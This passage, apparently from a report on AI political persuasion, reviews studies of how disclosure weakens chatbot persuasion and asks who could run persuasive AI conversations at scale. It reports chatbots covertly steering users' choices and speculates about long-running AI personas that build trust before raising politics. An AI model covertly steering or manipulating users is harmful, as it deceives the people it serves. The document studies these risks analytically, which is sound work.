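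Learning about a source's motives has a larger effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested arguments on 60 British policy issues. A label made little difference, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them and showing them its exact instructions reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed one of their own misconceptions about economic policy with ChatGPT. Those told that the model was biased against their party were persuaded 28% less and argued back more. Even a short general warning about AI persuasion offered some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

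One experiment points the other way. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 9.1 points even when they knew it would try to persuade them. The warning weakened the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the interval runs from weakening it by 6.1 points to strengthening it by 2.5, so a sizeable loss is still possible. People may also care less about a persuader's motives when it offers facts they can check than when it argues for a policy.

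Good arguments can therefore still persuade readers who have some distrust of the source. If a warning reduced a 12.9-point effect by 28%, about 9 points would remain, still more than the ordinary online workers achieved with no warning. Readers might react much more strongly to learning that a foreign intelligence service wrote the message than to hearing that a chatbot leans towards the other party, but these experiments didn't measure that difference.

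Distrust can also stop people from listening at all, and experiments that require participants to finish the conversation miss this effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research forces exposure and doesn't examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate. Outside an experiment, someone who suspects a stranger's motives can choose not to reply, and then even an excellent argument has no effect.

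In these studies, persuasion weakens most when people learn who is behind a message. Influence operations hide their identity, and fluent text helps them do so. But openly state-owned outlets such as RT can't hide their owner, so better text helps them mainly with people who already trust them or don't mind who owns them.

### Who can hold the conversations

A post takes the same work to write whether ten people read it or a million, but a conversation needs new text for each person. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take one employee about 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A model can hold them all at once. Even a large office would have struggled to do this with its existing staff. Models therefore make conversation cheaper and, for most actors, make it possible at this scale for the first time, but an actor benefits only if people are willing to talk.

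Political campaigns already have their supporters' phone numbers and a name that voters recognise. American campaigns have begun using AI to text with more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. These campaigns usually operate openly, so they are not influence operations, but a party that also runs a covert campaign could use the same contacts. A foreign operator with a stolen voter list would have voters' phone numbers but would not have their trust.

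A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to seek out conversations, because users come to it with questions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had participants choose a free book through a search engine or a chatbot that secretly promoted certain titles. The chatbot nearly tripled the share who picked a promoted book, and detection of the steering fell below 10%. Political views are evidently harder to change than a choice between unfamiliar books, since covert argument had so little effect in the study by Velez and colleagues. Still, if a chatbot with 100 million users shifted opinion by one percentage point, a million people would change sides. Only a few companies, and any governments able to pressure them, can reach that many users. A small group can put its own chatbot online but would have to attract users.

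Operators without either advantage can use personas that earn trust slowly. A model can keep hundreds of conversations going for months, remember what each person said and wait for a suitable moment to raise politics, work that would bore or exhaust a human employee. The MEK's agent avoided this slow process by impersonating an activist whose contacts already knew him. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not extend to competing with people the audience already trusts.

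Individuals can also reach an audience through forums that welcome argument. The Zurich team needed only 34 accounts because members of r/ChangeMyView had asked strangers to challenge their views. Few people with political views ask for this, so the method reaches a small and unusually open-minded group.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI's advantage in experiments carried over to real politics, there should be visible evidence of it by now, and that there is none. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of large shifts in public opinion, but it is weaker for small campaigns in private messages, which other users and outside investigators can't see.
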